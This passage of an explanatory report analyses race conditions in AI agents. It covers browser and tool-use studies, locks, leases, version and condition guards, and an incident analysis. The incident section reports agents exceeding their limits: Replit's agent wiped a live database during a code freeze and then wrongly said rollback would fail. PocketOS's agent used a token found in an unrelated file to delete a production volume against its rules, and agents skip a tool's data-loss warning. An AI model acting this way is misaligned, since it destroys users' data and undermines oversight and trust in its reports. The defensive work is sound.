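They labelled the tasks by hand, using AgentDojo's correct sequence of tool calls for each one. A task counted as vulnerable if one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call relied on it being unchanged. By this test, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

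This shows that check-then-act sequences are very common, but not that 85% of office tasks are dangerous. The label covers only the first of Bishop and Dilger's two conditions, that an interval exists. It doesn't measure how likely the fact is to change during the interval or how much harm the change would do. If an agent reads a calendar and then books a meeting, the worst outcome may be a double booking.

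Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures, with GPT-4o as the main model:

| Countermeasure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53. |
| Monitoring | A model labels risky pairs of tools in advance. A program then watches for those pairs and stops the agent. | It detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. |
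| Tool fusing | One combined tool replaces a risky pair. | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. |

Rewording the requests didn't make any safe task vulnerable, but it could do little to help because the original requests were so explicit that they largely determined which tools the agent had to use. A request like "delete the volume if nobody is using it" would also largely determine the tools.

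The monitor missed most of the vulnerable sequences because it evaluated pairs of tools only by their descriptions, while the researchers had also considered what the user wanted and how the agent planned to do it. For example, reading a file and then sending a message is risky only if the message depends on the file's contents.

Fusing the tools had the largest effect, because the model no longer spent time thinking between the two calls. The figures in the table come from the messaging environment. Across the 66 tasks, all three countermeasures together shrank the gap by about as much, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. GPT-4o, an older model, averaged less than two seconds between calls. A model that reasons for longer would leave a larger gap and gain more from fusing.

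Fusing has limits too. Lilienthal and Hong describe the fused tools as atomic, meaning indivisible, but the two calls still ran 0.07 seconds apart. A colleague could still act between them unless the system behind the tools blocks other changes. A fused tool must also decide without the model whether to make the second call. That is easy for "delete the volume if it has no users", but not if the agent has to read an email and judge whether the sender has cancelled an order. Fusing also covers only the pairs of calls that the monitor has flagged, so the full gap remains wherever the monitor misses a risk.

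With all three countermeasures, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could easily be due to chance. Both rates are far below the share of plans that were vulnerable (55 of 66), so the figures for runs and plans probably count different things.

### Web pages that change while the model thinks

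A browser agent can run into a race within a single step, because the page can change after the agent looks at it and before it clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent's thinking time at 5 to 15 seconds per step. Its example is from the Forbes website, where an advertisement can load late and cover part of the article. If an agent has already decided to click on that part, its click opens the advertisement instead.

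They tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. The artificial pages changed on a fixed schedule after the agent had looked at them. The cases fall into three groups:

- The layout changes. A pop-up covers a link, a rotating banner moves on, or a late advertisement pushes an item out of place.
- The information changes. The user wants a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500, but by the time it clicks "buy", the price is $700.
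- A time limit expires. A one-time password or a visual puzzle stops being valid before the agent submits its answer.

All ten agents failed every test in which information changed or a time limit expired, and seven also failed every layout test. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed all five layout tests.

The results differed because the agents specify clicks differently. The seven that failed gave a screen position, such as "400 pixels across and 300 down", where a different button can appear a moment later. The three that passed referred to the page element itself, so the click reached the intended link wherever it had moved, or failed if the link was gone. An element reference is like a file descriptor, which keeps referring to the same file even if the file name is reassigned. Neither guards against changes other than a switched target, so an agent can still click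 the intended "buy" button after the price has risen.

These results show that the agents had almost no protection against such changes. They don't measure how often the changes occur in normal use, because the artificial pages always changed at the worst time. Retrying also won't help if a password is valid for less time than the model needs for a step, because every new password will expire too.

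Jiang and colleagues added a defence to one of the agents that had failed every test. While the model thinks, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and relevant properties, and to the size of visible elements. It ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. Just before the click, a program checks this record. If it contains any changes, the program cancels the click and alerts the user.

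They ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the defence, the agent acted wrongly at least once in every case. Warning the agent in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which makes sense because a warning doesn't affect what happens to the page after the model has looked at it. With the defence, the agent never acted on a changed page. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action, compared with a typical thinking time of ten seconds.

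If a page changes at random once a minute on average, the defence reduces the chance of an accidental change during the gap from about 15% to 0.2%. The gap is shorter because an ordinary program makes the final check after the model has finished thinking.

The main drawback is unnecessary interruptions. Many websites constantly refresh advertisements and other elements unrelated to the agent's task, and the defence can't distinguish these changes from ones that matter. On a busy news site, it might cancel one click after another. The perfect score doesn't account for these interruptions, because a program that cancelled every click would also never act on a changed page. A more selective check would cover only the facts the click depends on, such as the price and the identity of the button.

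The defence also monitors the page rather than the system behind it. If the last ticket sells but the page still shows one available, the defence records no change and the click goes ahead. Similarly, the cloud provider's web page might still list the volume as unused after a colleague has attached it.

Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to exploit the remaining 0.13 seconds between check and action, because the model's thinking time varies and a website can't predict when the gap will come. Dean and Hu made a similar argument when they added random delays to their defence, but Borisov and colleagues defeated a randomised version as well. Unpredictable timing is a weak basis for security, even though a browser agent may be harder to time than a Unix program.

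Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agent could also look at the page after the click and have a model judge whether the result matches what the agent intended. This needs another model call for every action, and the model may judge wrongly. It would help with a click that opened the wrong article, since the agent can go back, but it would come too late for a non-refundable ticket or a deleted volume with no backup. To remove the gap between the last check and the click entirely, they propose that the agent send the browser a condition with each click, and that the browser carry it out only if the condition still holds.

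## Making the check part of the action

A guard is a test that the receiving system makes as part of carrying out an action, blocking the action if the test fails. A browser would be using a guard if it carried out a click only when a condition still held. For the storage volume, the agent would send "delete this volume if it has no users" as a single command. The provider would process that command entirely before or entirely after the colleague's request to attach the volume. If the attachment came first, the provider would refuse the deletion.

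The alternative is to stop anyone else from changing the relevant facts until the agent has acted, which is what a lock does.

### Locks and leases

A lock reserves a record for one program and makes the others wait. If the agent locks the volume at 11:00:00, checks it, deletes it and then releases the lock, the colleague's request at 11:00:04 waits, then fails because the volume is gone. This works only if every user and program that can attach volumes, including administrators and scheduled jobs, must acquire the same lock first.

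Locks can cause a deadlock, in which agents block each other and neither can continue. This happens if one agent has locked the volume and wants the archive, while another has locked the archive and wants the volume. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) also points out that most locking is unnecessary. If two programs each work on one of 1,000 records at a time, chosen at random, they need a lock only about once in every 1,000 transactions, but they acquire one every time.

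A program that crashes while it holds a lock could block other programs indefinitely. A lease avoids this by expiring. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a version for shared files in which the server lets no one change a file during the lease unless the holder agrees. If the holder has crashed, other programs wait only until the lease runs out. Gray and Cheriton estimated that even a ten-second lease on an unshared file would cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of what checking before every read would require.

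A language model may take ten seconds to write one command, so a ten-second lease can expire before the agent acts, leaving it without protection. The holder also gets slightly less than the full term, because it has to allow for message delays and differences between clocks. To prevent unprotected actions, the storage system has to test whether the lease is still valid when the delete command arrives, and that test is itself a guard.

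### Why agents shouldn't hold locks while they think

*Position* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, says that database transactions take microseconds, while model inference takes seconds to minutes. An agent that locks a volume and then reasons for five minutes makes everyone else wait that long. Agents also tend to read far more than they need, such as a whole code repository, so they would lock far more than they need too.

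*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on ten workloads in which agents had to use the same files or systems. In one, the first agent repairs services running a faulty version while the second copies one of them for a trial release. If the second agent reads the service before the repair and the first lists the services before the copy exists, the copy stays faulty although both agents did their jobs.

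| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Model usage compared with one agent at a time | Conflicts per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything until the task ends | 1.04× | not given | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Check for conflicts at the end and start again if there are any | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | not given |

Locking removed almost all the benefit of running agents in parallel, and restarting was slower than having the agents take turns. With no coordination, the agents were fast but passed only 13% of trials.

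CoAgent lets agents keep working and notifies them when another agent changes something they have read. Each agent then decides whether the change matters and which steps to redo. Accuracy was within 5% of that achieved when agents took turns. The method depends on the model's judgement, and with DeepSeek v4 flash, an agent misjudged whether a notification was relevant in 5% of trials.

Locks waste less computation if the agent obtains them before it starts. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, an agent that failed to get a lock dropped the operation and made no model calls beyond its initial planning, although someone still has to do that work later.

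Human approval makes locks even less practical, because a person may take half an hour to answer. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng (2026) considers a team that has spent 9 credits of a 10-credit daily budget and has a one-credit transfer awaiting approval. A single lock on the whole system would prevent overspending, but it would also delay unrelated work. The system could instead reserve one credit for the transfer, in effect locking only that credit, so that the budget can still cover the transfer when approval arrives. Or it could reserve nothing and check the budget again after approval.

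### Letting others continue and checking at the end

Kung and Robinson's alternative to locking is optimistic concurrency control. It assumes that conflicts are rare and gives each transaction up to three phases:

1. In the read phase, the program reads whatever it likes and makes its changes on private copies.
2. In the validation phase, the system looks for any transaction that has finished since this one started and has changed something this one read.
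3. If it finds none, the write phase makes the private copies public. Otherwise, the program discards its work and starts again.

In the simplest version, validation and writing together form a critical section, so nothing can change between them.

Long transactions can fail repeatedly. Suppose that, every ten minutes on average, somebody changes one of the records a program has read. A one-second transaction will fail about 0.2% of the time. An agent task that takes 30 minutes will fail 95% of the time, so it would need about 20 attempts, or ten hours, to succeed. Kung and Robinson's remedy is to block all other writes while a repeatedly failing transaction runs, which amounts to locking the whole database. Private copies are also a problem for agents, because a command to a live server takes effect immediately and the agent often needs to see the result before continuing.

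Both problems shrink if the system protects only the final action and the few facts that make it safe, instead of the whole task. Many databases support this with compare-and-swap, an operation that changes a value only if it still equals the value the program expects.

The web has a similar mechanism. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) describes how a server can label each version of a resource with an entity tag. A program that wants to change the resource sends the tag back in an If-Match header. If the resource has changed since the program read the tag, the tags differ, and the server must not carry out the request. It normally replies "412 Precondition Failed". For the volume, the agent would read tag "v17" at 11:00:00, the colleague's attachment would change it to "v18", and the provider would refuse a deletion request sent with "v17".

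The standard's one exception lets the server report success if the requested change appears to have happened already, since the agent may have missed an earlier reply. This can go wrong when two agents independently make identical requests. Suppose both read a counter at 4 and ask the server to set it to 5. The server may treat the second request as already done, leaving the counter at 5 when it should be 6.

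A server may also ignore If-Match altogether. The standard's wording sounds compulsory, but Thomson (2025) agreed on the working group's mailing list that it applies only to servers that choose to support the header. An agent's developers therefore need to confirm that a service enforces the header before relying on it.

*HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026), a draft proposal, sets stricter rules. The comparison and the change must happen as one step, so that nothing else, including background jobs and administrators' tools, can alter the data between them. The draft also covers servers that accept a request now and carry it out later. Checking only when the request is accepted doesn't protect the later change, so the server must make the change before it accepts the request, reserve the matched version, or compare again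 when it makes the change.

Tags normally belong to one view of an object. The tag on a volume's web page, for example, doesn't work as an If-Match condition for a delete command sent to a separate address. The IETF draft *Semantic Validators for HTTP* proposes a second kind of tag that identifies the object's underlying state, so different views can share it.

Checking at the time of a write protects only agents that write something. In a test from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, one agent wrote a support ticket twice, and a second agent read the first version and passed its decision on to others. The second agent had changed no records, so the system never checked what that agent had read.

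### Any change, or only a harmful one

An entity tag is a version check, which blocks an action if the record has changed at all since the agent read it. A condition check blocks the action only if the facts that make it safe are no longer true.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, illustrate the difference with an agent that wants to promote a data snapshot, making it the approved version of a dataset. The agent reads version 17 of the snapshot's record, which says that the snapshot has passed validation and that nobody has promoted it yet. Before the agent acts, one of three things happens:

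| Change | Version afterwards | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds an audit note to the record | 18 | Blocks | Allows |
| The snapshot fails validation | 18 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Someone writes a note in a separate monitoring table | 17 | Allows | Allows |

A version check can't distinguish between the first two changes, although only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe. The defence that cancelled a browser agent's click whenever the page changed also couldn't distinguish harmless changes from unsafe ones.

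A version check is more likely to block a safe action the longer the agent takes between reading and acting. If harmless changes to the volume's record occur once an hour on average, a ten-second gap between reading the record and deleting the volume leads to a needless block 0.3% of the time. With a 30-minute wait for approval, this rises to 39%.

Zheng and colleagues built a test system called ShiftGuard to compare the two kinds of guard. It covers sixteen operations on jobs, data pipelines, storage and access rights, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or revoking an expired role. The declared conditions for each operation are the right starting state, permission, intact data, and no sign that someone has already done it. ShiftGuard pairs situations that make an action unsafe with similar ones that leave it safe, then tries the same proposed action under each guard.

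The tests ran first in a simulator and then on a real database, PostgreSQL. In the PostgreSQL version, the command that changes the record also checks the condition, roughly "set promoted to true where validation is passed and promoted is false". In the main database test, a second program made its change at the worst possible moment. Each method was tested in 3,520 trials. The second program's change was harmless in 1,600 of them and made the action unsafe in another 1,600.

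| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Blocked after a harmless change | Safe completions, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check just before writing | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Version check on the whole system | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version check on the record | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

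The last column includes trials in which the second program had already produced the right result.

The 80% comes from the choice of test cases. Four fifths of the harmless changes altered the record and the rest altered only the monitoring table, so a working version check had to block exactly 80%. In another test, sixteen programs made changes at random times. As the researchers raised the share of harmless changes from 10% to 70%, the version check's needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. A company would need to check its own records to see where it falls in that range.

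The lock did well because an ordinary program held it only while checking and writing, which took about half a millisecond. The second program waited until the first released the lock. The lock affects only the order of events, so a snapshot can still fail validation just after being promoted.

The separate check gave no protection when the researchers forced a change between the check and the write. With random timing, at most 0.2% of attempts with the check resulted in unsafe writes, compared with up to 66% without any check. The gap was tiny because the program checked after the agent's simulated thinking time. So if the system offers no guard, a last-moment check is still worth making against accidental changes.

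### What a condition check misses

A condition check covers only the conditions that somebody has declared. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the declared conditions left out:

| Hazard | Where the change appears | Version check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approval for granting a role expires | Same record | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone promotes a newer snapshot | Same record | Blocks | Allows |
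| Another replacement of the same credential starts | Same record | Blocks | Allows |
| A job starts using a file that the agent is about to delete | Another table | Allows | Allows |
| The quota for extra workers runs out | Another table | Allows | Allows |

The condition check let all five unsafe actions through. The version check reacts to any change in the record, so it stopped three of the five even though no one had anticipated them.

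This makes a version check the safer default for an irreversible action whose conditions nobody is sure of. A needless block means another look and another model call, which is minor compared with losing a database. If harmless changes cause too many blocks, the guard could ignore only fields known not to matter, such as audit notes, and block when any other field changes. A forgotten condition in the same record would then cause an unnecessary block instead of an unsafe write, though Zheng and colleagues didn't test this compromise.

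Neither guard helps with facts in another table, and "volume has no users" might well be such a fact, since a provider could store attachments separately from volumes. The obvious repair is to add "and no attachment refers to this volume" to the delete command. Zheng and colleagues tested the equivalent for files, with 100 trials for each combination:

| Deletion command | Unsafe if the new use was saved before the command started | Unsafe if the two overlapped |
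|---|---|---|
| Checks only the file's own record | 100% | 100% |
| Also checks the table of uses | 0% | 100% |
| Locks the file's record first, then checks both | 0% | 0% |

The second version fails because PostgreSQL may check the data as it stood when the command began. If a job has added its use but hasn't finished saving it, the deletion misses it. In the third version, the job and the deletion both have to lock the file's record first, so the deletion waits until the job has finished and then finds the new use. Locking added about 0.2 milliseconds, but every program that can start using a file has to lock the record first too.

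Peng's budget example has the same structure. Two agents each transfer one credit from a different account, so version checks on the accounts pass. But together the transfers take the team from 9 credits to 11, over its limit of 10, so the guard has to cover the budget as well as the accounts.

If the fact an action depends on is in an outside service, a database lock cannot cover it. Zheng and colleagues had a program ask a separate service for permission and then write to the database. When they forced the service to withdraw permission between the two steps, 9.1% of all writes were unsafe. With random timing, at most 0.5% were. They suggest that the service issue a token that the database can validate as it makes the change.

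### Keeping the model out of the guard

A version check depends on knowing which version the agent read. Zheng and colleagues compared two ways of supplying that information, using 3,456 proposals from three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B). No unsafe writes got through when the surrounding program recorded the version as it fetched the data, but 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write when the model supplied the version in its proposal.

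The models sometimes recorded the wrong version number. Suppose a model reads version 17 of the snapshot's record but writes 18. If the snapshot then fails validation, its record moves to version 18, the numbers match, and the promotion goes ahead even though the snapshot failed. Phi-4-mini misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number accurately, and at most 1.1% of their decisions led to unsafe writes. Larger models would probably copy it accurately too, but the surrounding program can supply the number without relying on a model.

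A model's confidence can't replace a guard. The models put 87% of their proposals in the highest of ten confidence bands. Given one safe and one unsafe proposal, a model was more confident in the safe one about half the time, the same as chance. The larger Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B were no better. This makes sense, because the danger came from changes the models hadn't seen.

The guard's reply affects what the model does next. Zheng and colleagues showed four models, the original three and Llama-3.2-3B, a block in 1,839 cases where any retry would be unsafe:

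| What the model learned after the block | Tried again anyway |
|---|---|
| The version changed, plus data from a copy that could be out of date | 48.2% |
| The version changed, plus the current data | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, plus the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model current data and telling it that the action was no longer allowed. Naming the condition lowered the average retry rate by a further 3.6 percentage points, less than the preset five-point threshold for a meaningful effect. Retry rates also varied widely between models. After the least informative reply, Llama-3.2-3B retried 96.5% of the time and Phi-4-mini 21.8%.

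A condition check would block these retries again, so they mostly waste time. But a version check might let one through. If the program fetches the new version number and attaches it to the old command, the numbers match and the unsafe action goes ahead. Jurkovikj's draft therefore forbids a client to retry merely by swapping in the new tag. The client must first check the current state and decide whether its change still makes sense.

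The four models that produced the retry figures were small and compressed, and they ran with extended reasoning turned off. A stronger model might retry less often, even after a vague reply. The results for the guards depend much less on the model, because the database enforces the guards whatever the model writes.

### Rechecking only what a change affects

Lyu and colleagues, the team behind the £80 refund example (not the CoAgent team), combine the two kinds of check in a system called ATR. It works as follows:

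1. When the agent reads a fact, ATR stores its value and version.
2. When the agent decides to act, ATR stores the action's preconditions as small tests that ordinary code can run, and links each to the facts it depends on. The model's written reasoning doesn't count as a test.
3. When a fact changes, and again just before the action, ATR reruns the tests linked to the changed facts.
4. If the action is still justified, ATR sends it to the target system with the versions of the facts it has just checked. The target carries out the action only if those versions still match. If they don't, ATR rechecks.

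The condition check tests whether the refund has become wrong during the half-hour wait for approval. The version check then covers only the brief gap between ATR's last look and the payment. A harmless change is unlikely in that gap and would only lead to another quick recheck.

ATR has four possible responses to a change:

| Change while the £80 refund awaits approval | Response |
|---|---|
| The limit falls from £100 to £90 | Keep the refund as it is |
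| The customer's display name changes | Refresh the name and keep the refund |
| A correction shows that the item wasn't defective | Replan, because the refund is no longer justified |
| The limit falls to £50, or another worker pays the refund | Block the payment |

If several tests give different answers, the most severe wins. If a test for something critical can't run, ATR blocks the action.

Lyu and colleagues ran ATR 210,000 times on refunds, cloud repairs and purchasing, and it gave the intended response every time. A system that replanned after every version change also prevented all the unsafe actions, but it discarded all 84,000 plans that were still sound. The runs repeat only 15 different changes, so their large number adds little evidence. The experiment used no language model, and the researchers wrote both the preconditions and the correct answers. It shows that the mechanism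 works when someone has declared the right conditions.

In a separate test with saved workflows, ATR ran an average of 0.6 tests per change, compared with 6 for a system that reran every test. With 4,093 recorded facts, it took 9 microseconds instead of 2,596. Both times are negligible compared with a model call. Just before acting, ATR also has to fetch the current version of every fact the action needs, and these timings leave out network delays.

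Two further experiments show the limits of this protection. In the first, the refund limit was stored separately from the order and was lowered just after ATR's last check. The target let all 100 invalid refunds through when it compared only the order's version, but stopped all 100 when it also compared the limit's version. The second experiment randomly removed the link between an action and the one fact that made it unsafe. With 1%, 5% and 10% of links missing, ATR wrongly allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe actions. Each missing link let an unsafe action through because nothing else in ATR would catch it. When it is unclear which facts a test depends on, ATR can link the test to everything the agent read, though this means more rechecking. That doesn't help if the test itself is missing.

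### Actions that no guard covers

A guard needs one system that can both check the relevant facts and carry out or block the action. Many actions have no such system. For example, an agent might copy data to one company's archive, delete the original from another company's servers and email the owner. No single system can make all three happen together or not at all, and the mail server has no way to check whether the deletion succeeded. Similarly, a courier can deliver a parcel just after the customer cancels the order. The remaining options are to undo mistakes, avoid duplicates or delay the part that can't be undone.

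In database research, a saga is a series of steps, each with a planned way to reverse it. If a step fails, the system reverses the earlier ones. CoAgent requires each tool to register an undo step, such as restoring the previous configuration, before it changes anything. Lyu and colleagues distinguish changes that can safely be repeated from those that can't. Setting a limit to £90 twice has the same effect as setting it once, but creating an invoice twice produces two invoices.

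Undoing a step doesn't always restore the original situation. The agent can email a correction, but the owner may already have acted on the first message. A deleted volume can be restored only if a copy exists. And if a colleague has since set the limit to £70, restoring the agent's earlier value of £100 would erase that change, so the undo command needs a guard too.

Duplicate actions often happen when a reply gets lost. An agent requests a refund, the request times out, and the agent can't tell whether the customer has the money. It can attach an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same on every retry. The payment service records the labels it has processed and doesn't pay twice for the same one. This prevents the agent from repeating its own refund, but not from repeating someone else's, which would carry a different label or none. One of the faulty guards that Zheng and colleagues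 tested looked for such a label instead of the effect itself, so it let through duplicates of work that another program had already done. The service therefore also needs to check whether anyone has already refunded the order.

Staged release holds an action back until the system has checked it. For an email about a refund, the usual method is an outbox. The database saves the message in the same transaction as the refund, and a separate program sends it afterwards. If the refund fails, the message never enters the outbox. *ATM* (2026), a paper on coordinating coding agents, describes two systems, Atomix and Cordon, that hold or validate an agent's tool calls before their effects become permanent. Holding an action back doesn't work if the agent needs to see its result before choosing the next step. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) also points out that outboxes and receivers that ignore duplicates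 can't guarantee exactly-once delivery across different systems. If the sending program crashes after sending a message but before recording it, it will send the message again unless the mail service recognises the duplicate.

The provider can also delete a volume in stages. At 11:00 it would make the volume unavailable but keep the data for a week, so that anyone who still needed it would notice and could get it back. The permanent deletion at the end of the week would be a separate command with its own guard, because someone may have restored the volume by then.

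## Whether failure to recheck explains known incidents

Language-model agents have destroyed live databases, emails and personal files. If they did so because the facts had changed since they last looked, rechecks and version checks could have prevented much of the damage. An incident fits that explanation only if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Did the agent once hold a true belief that the action relied on?
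2. Did the world then change and make that belief false?
3. Would a fresh look just before the action have shown the change?
4. Would the agent then have acted differently?

If an agent deletes the storage volume after a colleague attached it at 10:40, and would have stopped on seeing the new user, the answer to all four questions is yes. If the agent never looked at the volume's users, the answer to the first question is no, although a check at 11:00 would still have prevented the deletion. Whether a check would have helped depends only on the last two questions, so checks can also prevent incidents that stale beliefs did not cause.

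The AWS outage of October 2025 gets four yeses, but ordinary programs caused it. The best-known incidents with language-model agents mostly turn out differently.

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. According to Gupta's analysis, which WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) follows, Gemini's command to create the subfolder failed, but Gemini didn't detect the failure and began moving the files.

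On Windows, a command that moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead. Suppose the missing folder was called "project" and the files were A, B and C. The first command renames A to "project". The second gives B the same name and overwrites A, and the third does the same with C and overwrites B. Gupta lost every file except the last this way.

The folder had never existed, so the first two answers are no. The last two are probably yes, because a directory listing would have shown the folder was missing, and Gemini could have tried again to create it. An expiry time would not have prompted that listing, since the false belief may have been only seconds old. Gemini needed to check the result of its own command, as GPT-5.5 did when it failed to start the login service it had just built.

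### Replit and the code freeze

The same month, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, although he had ordered a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. It ran the destructive commands after some of its database queries returned nothing.

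The agent may have concluded from those empty results that there was no data to lose. If so, its belief was based on an observation but was false from the start. Rerunning the query would probably have produced the same empty result, though counting all the records might have revealed the mistake.

Or the agent may have thought it was working on a test copy. That was false too, because Replit then used one database for previews, testing and the live app, as heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* explains. Lemkin hadn't realised this either.

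The incident might have involved a stale belief if the database had held only test data at the start of the project, when wiping it would have been harmless. But the fourth answer would still be doubtful. The freeze was the clearest reason to stop, and an agent that ignored repeated orders to change nothing might also have ignored a count of the records.

Lemkin recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature, which the agent had told him wouldn't work. He described the product as a demo app, according to heise online, but said he had lost about 100 hours of work.

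### PocketOS and the wrong volume

The agent that deleted PocketOS's volume had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, gives the company's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, which agrees with Crane's post.

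The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed volume deletions. One command then removed the live database along with the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

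If the agent's explanation is right, the first answer is no, because the agent never established which environments used the volume. Looking this up would probably have shown the mistake, and the agent might then have stopped, since it apparently meant to affect only staging. But its rules also prohibited destructive commands the user hadn't requested, and nobody had asked it to delete even a staging volume.

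A condition check such as "delete this volume if no service is using it" could have blocked this deletion even though the agent had never looked at the volume, because the check doesn't depend on an earlier observation. A version check could also have helped if Railway had refused every deletion request without a version number, because the agent would have had to read the volume's record to get one. But reading the record would have helped only if it showed which environments used the volume.

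Railway already had a 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes, which Abdelwahab describes on the company's blog, but it covered only deletions through the dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explains that deletions through the API (the interface for programs) were immediate and permanent. An agent that knew only about the dashboard's grace period could wrongly think it had two days to undo an API deletion. Reading the API documentation would correct that belief, but checking the volume again wouldn't.

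When Crane wrote his post, he didn't know whether he would get the data back. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered it and extended the 48-hour grace period to API deletions.

Prisma, which makes database tools, describes a similar mistake. An agent that was supposed to change one field in a database's structure dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed to the live database. The agent was acting on a stale belief if the file pointed to a test database when the agent read it and somebody edited it afterwards, but not if the file had pointed to the live database all along.

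Prisma's tool warns before it discards data, and blocks the command if nobody is there to answer. But the error message names the option that skips the warning, and agents use it. Zheng and colleagues found that the wording of a block changes how often a model tries again.

### The mailbox and the lost instruction

Summer Yue's agent, OpenClaw, deleted emails after context compaction removed the instruction to wait for approval. The agent had initially believed, correctly, that it needed her permission, and this remained true because Yue hadn't changed her mind.

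So the second answer is no. The third is also no if the agent looks only at the mailbox, because the emails don't record what Yue told it.

### DataTalks.Club and the swapped state file

The deletion at DataTalks.Club, an online community offering free data engineering and machine learning courses, comes closest to a yes on all four questions. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to set up a second website on the same cloud infrastructure. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. Grigorev's interview in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* shows that a later step mattered more.

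Grigorev managed the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes everything recorded there. He thought this file was in online storage, but it was on his old computer. So on the new laptop, Terraform started with an empty list and planned to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six.

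That plan was a useful warning, but Grigorev had let Claude run commands without asking for permission. Claude was already creating the resources while he was still wondering about the number. He stopped it and told it to remove only the new duplicates, leave the live system alone, and show him a list first. The next steps changed what "destroy" would delete:

| Step | What the state file listed | What "destroy" would have deleted |
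|---|---|---|
| Claude creates some duplicates and Grigorev stops it | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| Claude removes duplicates one at a time | The duplicates | Any duplicates that remained |
| Grigorev copies over an archive from his old computer, and Claude unpacks it into the working folder | The live system | The live system |
| Claude suggests "destroy" because deleting items one at a time is slow, and Grigorev agrees | The live system | The live system |

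All four answers are yes for Grigorev's belief that "destroy" would delete only the duplicates. The belief became false when Claude unpacked the archive. Terraform can list what it would delete before it deletes anything, and that list would have included the live database. Grigorev had explicitly told Claude not to touch the live system, so he would surely have stopped if he had seen it.

What Claude believed is less clear. It had unpacked the archive itself, so the change was in its transcript, and it could have worked out that the state file was different. If it still thought the file listed only duplicates, its belief was stale too, and a fresh list would probably have stopped it. But it might never have considered what the file contained.

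Grigorev says he wouldn't have made this mistake by hand, because he would never have unpacked the live system's state file into that folder and then run "destroy". He knew what the command did but didn't know that Claude had changed the file. When a person and an agent share a task, either can make changes that leave the other's assumptions out of date.

Alexey Grigorev's approval didn't prevent the deletion because it relied on the same false belief. A reader of his newsletter asked whether the deletion would still have happened with an automatic stop before dangerous commands. The reply, apparently Grigorev's, was "Most likely", because he had seen the command and thought it was fine. A pause would have helped only if it had also shown him the current list.

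The deletion took down the live site and its database, which held two and a half years of records, according to Tom's Hardware. AWS had also deleted the automatic backups but had kept a hidden copy of one, which it restored about a day later.

Rechecking could also have missed the problem with the backups. The system made a backup every night at 2 a.m., so Grigorev could have checked just before the deletion and correctly concluded that one existed. The deletion then removed it. The same would have happened at PocketOS. A safe deletion therefore requires a backup that will survive it, and a list of backups doesn't necessarily show whether one will.

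### The verdicts

| Incident | Once true? | Then changed? | Would a look have shown it? | Would the agent have acted differently? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | No | No | Yes | Probably | Never-true belief |
| Replit | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps, with a different query | Doubtful | Ignored rule, and probably a never-true belief |
| PocketOS | No | No | Probably | Perhaps | Never-true belief and ignored rule |
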